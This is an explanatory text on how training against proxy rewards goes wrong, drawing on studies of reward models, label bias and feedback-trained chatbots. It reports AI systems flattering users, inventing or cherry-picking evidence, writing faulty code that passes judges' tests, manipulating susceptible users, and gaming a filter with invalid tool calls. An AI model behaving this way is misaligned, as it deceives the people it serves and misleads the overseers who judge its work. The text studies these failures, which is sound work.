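The proxies described so far produce a number, but a generative reward model is a model judge that reads two answers and writes down which is better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges to compare short stories. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its labels on other pairs to train two kinds of judge, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One kind gave only a verdict, and the other wrote out its reasoning first.

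The researchers then used each judge to train a policy. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and training raised the chosen story's probability relative to the other's. Every ten steps, the researchers used the gold judge's verdicts to calculate the policy's Elo rating.

On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with gold more often than the verdict-only judges at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak gold rating. The average difference was 126 points, which means that the better policy's story would win about 67% of gold's comparisons. Training a judge for longer could also increase its agreement with gold but lead to a worse policy. A reasoning judge that agreed with gold on 79.2% of pairs trained a better policy than a later version of itself that agreed on 82.3%.

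In one run, the policy was clearly over-optimised against its own reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. That fall means the earlier policy's story would win about 85% of gold comparisons with the later policy's. Testing the judge on human-written stories could not have predicted this, because the policy's stories become less like them during training. Two judges with the same accuracy on such a test can also err on different pairs, and some errors change the policy more than others.

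The comparison does not show that reasoning is the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. Each setting was run once, and in three of the eight settings the interval for the difference in peaks included zero. The results on judge size are easier to use. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a gold rating of 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge, against 1,488 with a judge of its own size. In another set of runs, with a verdict-only judge, making the penalty for diverging from the starting policy fifty times weaker raised the peak gold rating from under 400 to 1,122. A strong penalty can therefore do more harm than good, at least in runs this short.

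### Finding the peak in best-of-n sampling

A developer who uses best-of-n sampling can change n at any time without retraining. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how to choose n. In their toy example, proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), where x is the proxy score, so it is highest near the 92nd percentile. A single random draft averages 19% of the maximum true reward, the highest-scoring of 12 drafts averages 68%, and the highest-scoring of 80 averages 32%. The average true reward peaks at 12 or 13 drafts because the selected draft's average percentile is then about 92.

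Their main theorem is that, for any bounded true reward, the average result either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. This is too strong as stated, because the target gain in the flattery example changes direction twice and would still do so if the extreme values were capped. The conclusion holds if the average true reward, as a function of the proxy score, changes direction at most once.

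The theorem is the basis for HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the peak. It takes a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which one more draft stops helping. If the curve can turn more than once, the solution might be a trough, so a developer should also check the gain on either side. HedgeTune needs true scores only once, but for outputs of all qualities, so the support company would have to send some customers replies that its proxy ranked low.

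Khalaf and colleagues also ran the gold-reward experiment with proxies of only 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Over-optimisation was more pronounced with fewer comparisons and when the experimenters reversed 25% of the labels at random. In some runs, any selection at all lowered the gold score, so the best n was 1. Aouad and colleagues changed a larger share of labels and still found steady growth, but their proxies were at least 13 times as large, and the label errors were mostly on pairs with nearly equal gold scores, where a wrong label has little effect.

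### Errors that the gold reward shares

A gold-reward experiment measures how far a proxy departs from another model. Suppose the gold model in the flattery example also rewards flattery, adding 2 to the score of a flattering draft where the target score falls by 2. The gold gain is then half the proxy gain for any number of drafts, or about 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7 for 10, 100 and 1,000 drafts. The gold curve would rise steadily and researchers would see no over-optimisation, although the target gain would already be negative at 100 drafts.

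Errors of this kind are likely, because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels and so learns its biases too. Using different model families for the two, as Aouad and colleagues did, does not prevent this. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between labels and what people want. In one of their examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold model scored a definition of a pothole higher (0.55) than the correct answer, "A sponge" (0.48).

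The story-writing experiment has a similar problem. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained by a verdict-only judge began with the same line, yet the gold judge still rated that policy above the competing one. The gold judge was also verdict-only and came from the same model family as the other judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger model from that family to compare the two kinds of policy, it preferred those trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

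A falling gold curve isn't conclusive either, because the gold judge was trained on human-written stories and its scores may become unreliable on the unusual text that a heavily optimised policy produces. In practice, more comparisons and larger proxies probably still allow more optimisation, because both help the proxy reproduce whatever labels it is trained on. The position of the peak does not carry over, though, and if the labels also differ systematically from the target, the true peak may come much earlier than the peak of the gold curve.

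### When the policy supplies its own reward

Problems with known answers avoid this difficulty, because a checker can measure accuracy without a gold model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used such problems in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* to test two proxies that cost almost nothing because they come from the policy itself. Self-certainty rewards the policy for being confident in its own output. Majority voting samples several answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. That answer is a pseudo-label, meaning a label produced by a model.

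When self-certainty was the reward, accuracy collapsed under long training in every setting. Majority voting worked only for a Qwen model with extra training in mathematics, but it worked for that model in both mathematics and science. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. A model in this state does not recover, because once all its sampled answers agree, every advantage is zero.

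Wrong labels did much less harm when they were fixed in advance. The experimenters replaced the correct answers to some questions with the policy's most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% of the answers made little difference in most settings, and the Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% replaced. With majority voting, a policy that drifts towards a wrong answer turns that answer into the label, whereas the correct labels in a fixed set stay the same however the policy changes.

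The starting policy also mattered. The standard, instruction-tuned version of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained nothing from majority voting. Rahman and colleagues took the untuned version, trained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on about 43,500 solutions with the reasoning written out. Majority voting then improved its accuracy substantially, but not when they fine-tuned it on the same problems without the reasoning. These were small models, and the successes were all in mathematics and science, where a good policy's most common answer is often right.

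## Systems trained on approval, clicks and spending records

The experiments described so far had an answer key or a gold model, which showed when a proxy became misleading. Deployed systems have neither, so the gap between proxy and target stays hidden until somebody measures the target separately. Researchers have measured this gap for a health-care algorithm and for Twitter's ranking of posts, and OpenAI has described how it missed such a gap in ChatGPT.

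### Spending as a stand-in for medical need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use commercial software to help decide who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example. The algorithm is meant to estimate a patient's need for care, but the manufacturer trained it to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Insurance claims already contain this figure, and sicker people tend to cost more.

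The researchers obtained risk scores, claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, and compared patients with the same score. Costs in the following year were nearly equal, at $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients with the median score. But Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of risk, the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Testing the score only against cost, its training label, would have revealed little wrong with it.

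The algorithm did not use race as an input. The difference came from the label, because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care, distrust and doctors' own biases all contribute. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understates Black patients' need. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

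They then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the 3% of cases that each model ranked highest. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
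| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions found about 40% more of them than the model trained on total costs, and its top group had nearly twice the share of Black patients. However, it captured about a quarter less spending. All three labels look reasonable by the usual measures of accuracy, and they differ sharply only in the last column.

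The cost label did help identify sick patients. The 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, three and a half times their share. The patients the hospital actually enrolled made up 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of the chronic conditions. A group of the same size would have had 4.7% if chosen by highest predicted cost, and 7.6% if chosen by worst predicted health. The group chosen by cost would have been 17.2% Black, compared with 19.2% of the patients actually enrolled. The comparison with actual enrolment is a simulation, and it favours the model because real enrolment also depends on eligibility rules. Still, a proxy can improve on existing practice on average while ranking one group of patients too low.

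The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only the training label, to an index that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a recalculation on existing data, and Obermeyer and colleagues report no results from enrolling patients with the new score. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because the programmes aim to help the patients who would benefit most, and the health systems assume that these are the sickest.

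### When an extra input makes a score worse

Developers who can't get a better label can still choose which inputs to give the model. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that under label bias, meaning systematic error in the label, an input that improves prediction of the proxy can worsen prediction of the target. The usual advice to include every available input can therefore fail.

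The main example is the scores that help US judges decide whom to detain before trial. The target is future crime and the proxy is future arrest. If two people each have two past arrests, but the first lives in a heavily policed district where half of all offences lead to arrest and the second lives where a fifth do, the first has probably committed about four offences and the second about ten. If their chances of offending again are 40% and 60%, their chances of a new arrest are 20% (half of 40%) and 12% (a fifth of 60%). A model that knows the district correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, and so ranks the person less likely to offend as the greater risk. A model that doesn't know the district gives both people the average, 16%.

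The theorem behind this compares mean squared error on the target with and without the extra input. Adding the input changes the error by

V − 2C,

where both terms concern people who look identical on the other inputs. V is the variance that the new input adds to their predictions, and C is the covariance between those predictions and the target. With a perfect label, C equals V and the error falls by V. In the example, with equal numbers of both kinds of people, V is 0.04² = 0.0016 and C is −0.04 × 0.10 = −0.004, so the error rises by 0.0096. The input does harm whenever C is zero or negative, and also when C is positive but smaller than half of V. If the label differs from the target only by independent noise, extra inputs generally help, as the usual advice assumes.

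The developer has the data for V and the predictions, but C depends on the unobserved target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could not calculate C from 25,918 real felony cases, because nobody records the offences that the police miss, so they simulated future offending under different assumptions. Leaving out the district gave better predictions if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, and including it gave better predictions if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Nobody can tell from the arrest data alone which assumption is right.

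A record of the target exists for the spending algorithm. The same researchers trained two models to predict cost from synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, excluding past spending and demographic details. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size they tested, and it also selected more Black patients. Both models still learned from the biased label, so dropping inputs is only a partial remedy. The result does suggest that a set of outcome labels too small to train a model might still be enough to show which inputs to leave out.

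### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media platforms usually choose posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this proxy with whether users say they want to see such tweets, a target closer to what they want.

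The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

Engagement ranking slightly improved this outcome. Participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it selected also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across the whole timeline, its choices left users feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. A platform that looked only at the average rating would have seen a small gain and missed the lower ratings for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments, which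 measured time spent on the platform, also favoured the algorithm.

Milli and colleagues tested a different label by ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's stated preferences and keeping the top ten. The new timeline contained less anger and less partisanship than the engagement timeline. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. Stated preferences therefore also have a systematic error if the target includes exposure to opposing views. A variant that broke ties between equally rated tweets in favor of those with less out-group hostility greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side.

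This re-ranking was a simulation, and nobody used the resulting timeline. It relied on survey answers that users had already given, but a platform would have to predict most answers because few users fill in surveys. The pool of tweets was also small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of it. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how large the benefit would be in practice.

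### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added another signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI intended the model to be more helpful while following the company's written rules of behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

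OpenAI found the gap only after release. Its standard tests had looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested they liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

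The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users who enjoy agreement will reward it in a trial as they do in training data. The behaviour that the new reward encouraged could therefore score well in the trial too, much as over-optimisation goes undetected when a gold model shares the proxy's errors. The expert testers, who judged by different standards, did notice something.

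It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Restoring the old model removed all of the changes at once, so the recovery cannot show which one was responsible. OpenAI gives no figure for the increase in sycophancy. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

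### Experiments that isolate the effect of approval

An experiment can separate these causes by changing only the training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward that imitates human judgements. They asked people to judge the same model's outputs on two tasks with known answers, before and after RLHF.

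In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each, while the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. A reward that imitated approval served as the proxy for correctness.

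For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users, and the other on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this kind of task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in its suite. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one judge's verdicts did with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

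| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. In the second row, the judges were wrong more than half the time. The best evidence that training made errors more convincing comes from questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, judges accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. With the general reward, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests and were harder to read.

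Hurried labelling does not fully explain this result, because the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward had no time limit. The short time limits during evaluation probably did make the judges easier to mislead. The policies were small by current standards, at 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models. Still, the experiment shows that a standard training method can raise approval without improving the work, even when nobody has designed the reward to encourage deception.

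Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied ratings from users instead of hired judges. They trained policies to earn good ratings from users simulated by language models, and the policies reliably learned manipulative behaviour. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, a policy could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who read 100 random conversations would see about two with susceptible users on average, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. Extra safety training and filtering the training data with model judges helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

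A later paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), argues that immediate feedback rewards a chatbot for raising the user's expectations, because the user has to guess how things will turn out. If a shopping assistant falsely claims that a product has a certain feature, the shopper may be pleased until the product arrives. The method therefore simulates what happens after the conversation and shows this to the rater before asking for a rating. Policies trained on this feedback served users better than those trained on immediate ratings, both in simulations and in evaluations with people. The electronics company could similarly simulate the week after a repair, but if the simulation never included the printer failing again, the label would be as misleading as a thumbs-up.

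### Why people choose labels that are easy to predict

Spending was a common choice of label in health care. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an industry evaluation that judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) studied how people make such choices when software lets them try many labels quickly.

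Their 48 participants were students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. Each had to build a model to identify students whose mental health or academic performance had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic. The survey data recorded neither directly, so participants had to construct a proxy label from ten yes-or-no answers. They could use one answer or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible labels. For any label they chose, the software quickly trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of positive cases the model found.

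Participants used two of four versions of the software. The basic version made no recommendations. The other three ranked the candidate labels by sensitivity, relevance to the goal, or both. A language model estimated relevance from the wording of the survey questions.

Participants who used the basic version or the sensitivity ranking chose labels that were easier to predict but less relevant than those chosen with the two versions that displayed relevance scores. The differences in relevance exceeded one standard deviation. Participants with the basic version typically started with relevant labels and drifted towards ones with higher sensitivity. They did not seem to notice the loss of relevance, since people in all four groups described their final choice as moderately relevant.

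Guo and colleagues attribute the drift to fast iteration, which lets people focus on raising a visible number. The experiment does not test this directly, because every version trained models quickly. It does show that displaying a relevance score changed people's choices. The pattern was the same when the researchers measured relevance by the participants' own comparisons of labels, so it is not just a result of using the same language model for both the displayed scores and the measure of success. Professionals who know the field might resist the drift better than students. They might also distrust a relevance score based on wording, which could rate "medical spending" as close to "medical need" even though the two diverge for Black patients.

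## Training on outcomes that arrive late and seldom

A developer who can observe the target result can train on it directly, but has to wait for it. The support company would save each reply with the customer's question and the probability the policy gave the reply. After 30 days it would check whether the fault had returned, add a reward to the saved record and update the policy. Reinforcement learning software usually computes the reward as soon as the output is finished, so the main technical change is to add a store for records that do not have a reward yet.

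*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows this procedure every day with forecasts. At 20:00 the system gives the policy 500 yes-or-no questions about events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The policy attempts each question four separate times, searching the web and stating a probability each time, and the system stores every attempt. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, computes the rewards and updates the policy. The update covers the policy's own search queries and reasoning but skips the text of the search results, which the policy did not write.

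Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, because the source had not yet published it or the event had been postponed or cancelled. The system discards these questions, which wastes the work of forecasting them and biases the training data towards events whose results appear on time.

### Records from an outdated policy

The policy has often changed by the time a result arrives. On the timetable above, the policy makes each evening's forecasts half an hour before it is updated on the previous evening's forecasts, so every record is one update old when it is used for training. If the support company updated its policy weekly, its 30-day records would be at least four updates old.

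Old records are a problem because policy-gradient training assumes that the outputs come from the current policy. The standard correction weights each record by the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If 10% of the old policy's replies included a question about the cable and 40% of the current policy's replies do, each old record with that question counts four times. This is right on average, but a few heavily weighted records can dominate an update and make it noisy. Developers often cap the weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some bias. Weighting also can't provide information about replies that the old policy never gave.

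Another solution is to choose an outcome that arrives quickly and release new versions just as quickly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

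0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the policy does best to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours, including a check for regressions before release. In a live comparison with the previous version, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company gives no margins of error. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of success than a key press, although faulty code can stay too.

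Composer's training also showed a danger in discarding records. Cursor at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file, and the policy learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts these attempts as failures. Discarding the forecasts carries less of this risk, because the policy cannot influence when a website publishes a result.

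Composer's users usually react within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but more informative, because the user will judge finished work. The support company cannot get feedback as quickly as Composer does, because it must wait 30 days to see whether a repair has lasted.

### Results that have not come in yet

A developer who doesn't want to wait may train on the results so far, but a result that hasn't arrived yet can look like a failure. Advertisers face this problem when they try to predict conversions, which are purchases or other valuable actions after a click on an advertisement. Google's *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert* explains that reports of conversions can arrive up to 90 days after the click, so recent performance can look worse than it is.

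*Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) describes a dataset from the advertising company Criteo in which 58.7% of conversions came within a day and the rest were spread over the following weeks. Waiting 30 days for every label leaves a model out of date by the time it is used, but counting every click that hasn't converted yet as a failure makes it predict too few conversions.

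Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) addresses this with a second model that predicts the delay. Let p be the probability that a click ever leads to a conversion, and suppose that the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ per day. A click that led to a conversion after d days has likelihood

p λ e^(−λd).

A click with no conversion after e days either will never lead to one or has not done so yet, so its likelihood is

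1 − p + p e^(−λe).

Both p and λ can depend on the user and the advertisement. Training adjusts the conversion model and the delay model together to make all the records as probable as possible. The developer then keeps only the conversion model, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains.

Suppose that 10% of clicks lead to a conversion, after an average of five days. Only 1.8% of clicks will have converted after one day, so a model trained on day-old records that counts the rest as failures would underestimate the rate by more than a factor of five. Of the clicks that haven't converted after one day, 8.3% still will, compared with about 0.6% of those that haven't converted after 15 days. Chapelle's model therefore treats an old click without a conversion as a nearly certain failure and learns much less from a recent one.

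A single exponential curve can fit conversion delays poorly. One that placed 58.7% of conversions in the first day would place about 99% within five days, which does not match the long tail in the Criteo data. Letting λ vary between users helps, and later models drop the exponential assumption. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) describes methods that give observed conversions more weight and apparent failures less, and proposes correcting the label of each apparent failure instead. In the example, a simple correction would label a day-old click without a conversion 0.083 instead of 0.

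For the support company, the error is reversed because the delayed event is the failure. A reply with no repair ticket after one week looks like a success, so a policy trained on one-week results would be rewarded for fixes that fail on the eighth day. The company could use the same two-part model, with p as the probability that the fault ever returns. Even very short delays need some rule of this kind. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user has not accepted a suggestion within ten seconds, which would produce false failures when a programmer reads slowly.

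### How often a group carries a signal

Scarcity causes trouble even when results arrive immediately, because a group whose outputs all succeed or all fail gives the policy nothing to learn from. With G outputs that each succeed independently with probability p, the group carries a signal with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
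| 1% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | nearly 100% |

At a success rate of 2%, only about 15% of groups of eight are useful, so the developer needs about 54 outcome labels for each useful group. Of the useful groups, 93% contain exactly one success. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows why such groups produce noisy updates. The update depends on the difference between the average successful output and the average failed one, and with only one success, the first average is just that output. If it succeeded by luck, training reinforces whatever else it contained.

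The range of workable success rates is still fairly wide. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) calculates that at least half of groups of eight carry a signal when the success rate is between about 8% and 92%. A group is most likely to carry a signal at 50%, but *PATS* (2026) warns that this is no reason to hold every task at that rate. This likelihood is a concave function of the success rate, so when tasks vary in difficulty, fewer groups are useful than the average success rate would suggest. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), named after three versions of this group-based training, finds that 44% of groups of eight carried no signal.

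One remedy, dynamic sampling, is to generate extra groups and discard those without a signal. This is reasonable when a program checks the answers, but a developer who buys each outcome must also pay for the discarded groups. Another remedy is to raise the success rate first. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) studies a warm-up stage before reinforcement learning and notes that at a success rate of p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Raising p from 2% to 10% would reduce this from 50 attempts to ten and increase the share of groups of eight that have a signal from 15% to 57%. If p is already above 50%, a warm-up makes such groups rarer, but only because the policy succeeds most of the time.

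These calculations assume that the developer can see the outcome of several attempts at the same prompt. The support company sees one result per customer, so it would have to compare replies to different customers, and some of the difference in results would come from the customers and their printers.

### Learning from forecasts

Forecasting avoids this difficulty. A forecast normally has no effect on the event, so a trainer can grade every forecast in the group against the same result. The forecasts also rarely earn identical rewards, because each one is a probability.

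The reward usually comes from the Brier score, (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is lowest at f = q, so a forecaster does best by reporting the probability it considers true. Scores with this property are called proper.

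Training with a proper score can still favour overconfident forecasts if the rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation, as in the advantage formula given earlier. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01. If it does not happen, they are 0.49 and 0.81. The 90% forecast is better 70% of the time, but its errors are large enough the rest of the time that its average is worse, 0.25 against 0.21. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of these differences, so in a group of two the better forecast always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. Training then favours the 90% forecast on balance. *Future-as-Label* subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

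Developers can also train on events that have already happened, which provide thousands of outcomes without any wait. But the model may have access to the answer, either because its original training data covered the event or because it retrieves an article written afterwards. It would then earn a high reward for recall, which is useless for forecasting future events.

*Future-as-Label* uses only events decided after the model's knowledge cutoff, and gives the model only news articles published before the forecast date. A separate model reads later reports and decides what happened, without seeing the forecasts. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual result, which is another proper score. Training on 5,120 questions improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.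 A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.211. The smaller model before training did hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%, so it had plenty of room to improve. Training also cut its calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, by about half.

In that study, the researchers supplied the model's articles. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the policy run its own searches during training, which creates more opportunities for the answer to leak. They used 2,113 past questions from the betting site Polymarket and filtered all retrieved material in three stages. The first blocks prediction-market sites, the second removes material dated after the forecast, and in the third a language model judges whether each remaining result reveals the answer. A strict filter can leave the policy with little to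 read. In one published run, the policy had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter rejected both pages it tried to open, and one of its searches returned a single article, from August 2024.

The trained policy is a Qwen model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. It averaged 0.254 on 265 new questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model. Afifi and colleagues present this as a win over the leading models they tested, but with so few questions, such a small gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Both scores are also slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.189 on the same questions. Training clearly changed the policy's behaviour, since it submitted a forecast on nearly every question, up from 79%, and its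 calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

*FutureWorld* avoids this leakage by training models to forecast events that have not yet happened. Over eight days of training, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters generally became more accurate and better calibrated on one set of 500 questions. However, the models could read prediction markets, so some of the gain may come from copying the crowd's estimate. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding the market price worsened models' Brier scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the largest improvement they got from training.

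### Credit for a result with many causes

A forecast ends in one number, but many results depend on a long series of decisions. The simplest approach gives every step the same advantage, as *Future-as-Label* does for every token of a forecast's reasoning. Good steps are then reinforced only because they occur more often in successful attempts, a pattern that is hard to detect when many other steps affect the result. If 90 daily decisions contribute equally and independently to a quarter's profit, the quality of any one decision correlates with the profit at only about 0.11. The correlation rises to 0.18 with 30 decisions and 0.45 with five.

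Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) study this problem in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* with SMB Bench, a simulated produce wholesaler built by their company, Oro AI. A language model buys stock each morning for 90 days. If stock runs short, some restaurant customers order less in later weeks, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short can cut those customers' orders by two-thirds. The model can set a rule to cover shortages with emergency purchases at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule.

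The company first tried a proxy that scored only each morning's onion order, based on the profit it seemed to add compared with the fixed rule. Training raised this score, but the gains did not carry over to other stores, and profit over the full 90 days fell. Bansal and colleagues do not report the size of the fall. The best onion order depends on what else is on the truck, because suppliers charge a fee when an order is too small. Stock bought today also affects waste on later mornings, and money spent on onions is not available for emergency purchases. The proxy encouraged large orders that sometimes exceeded the storage space, and in early prototypes the warehouse refused up to 306 cases a quarter.

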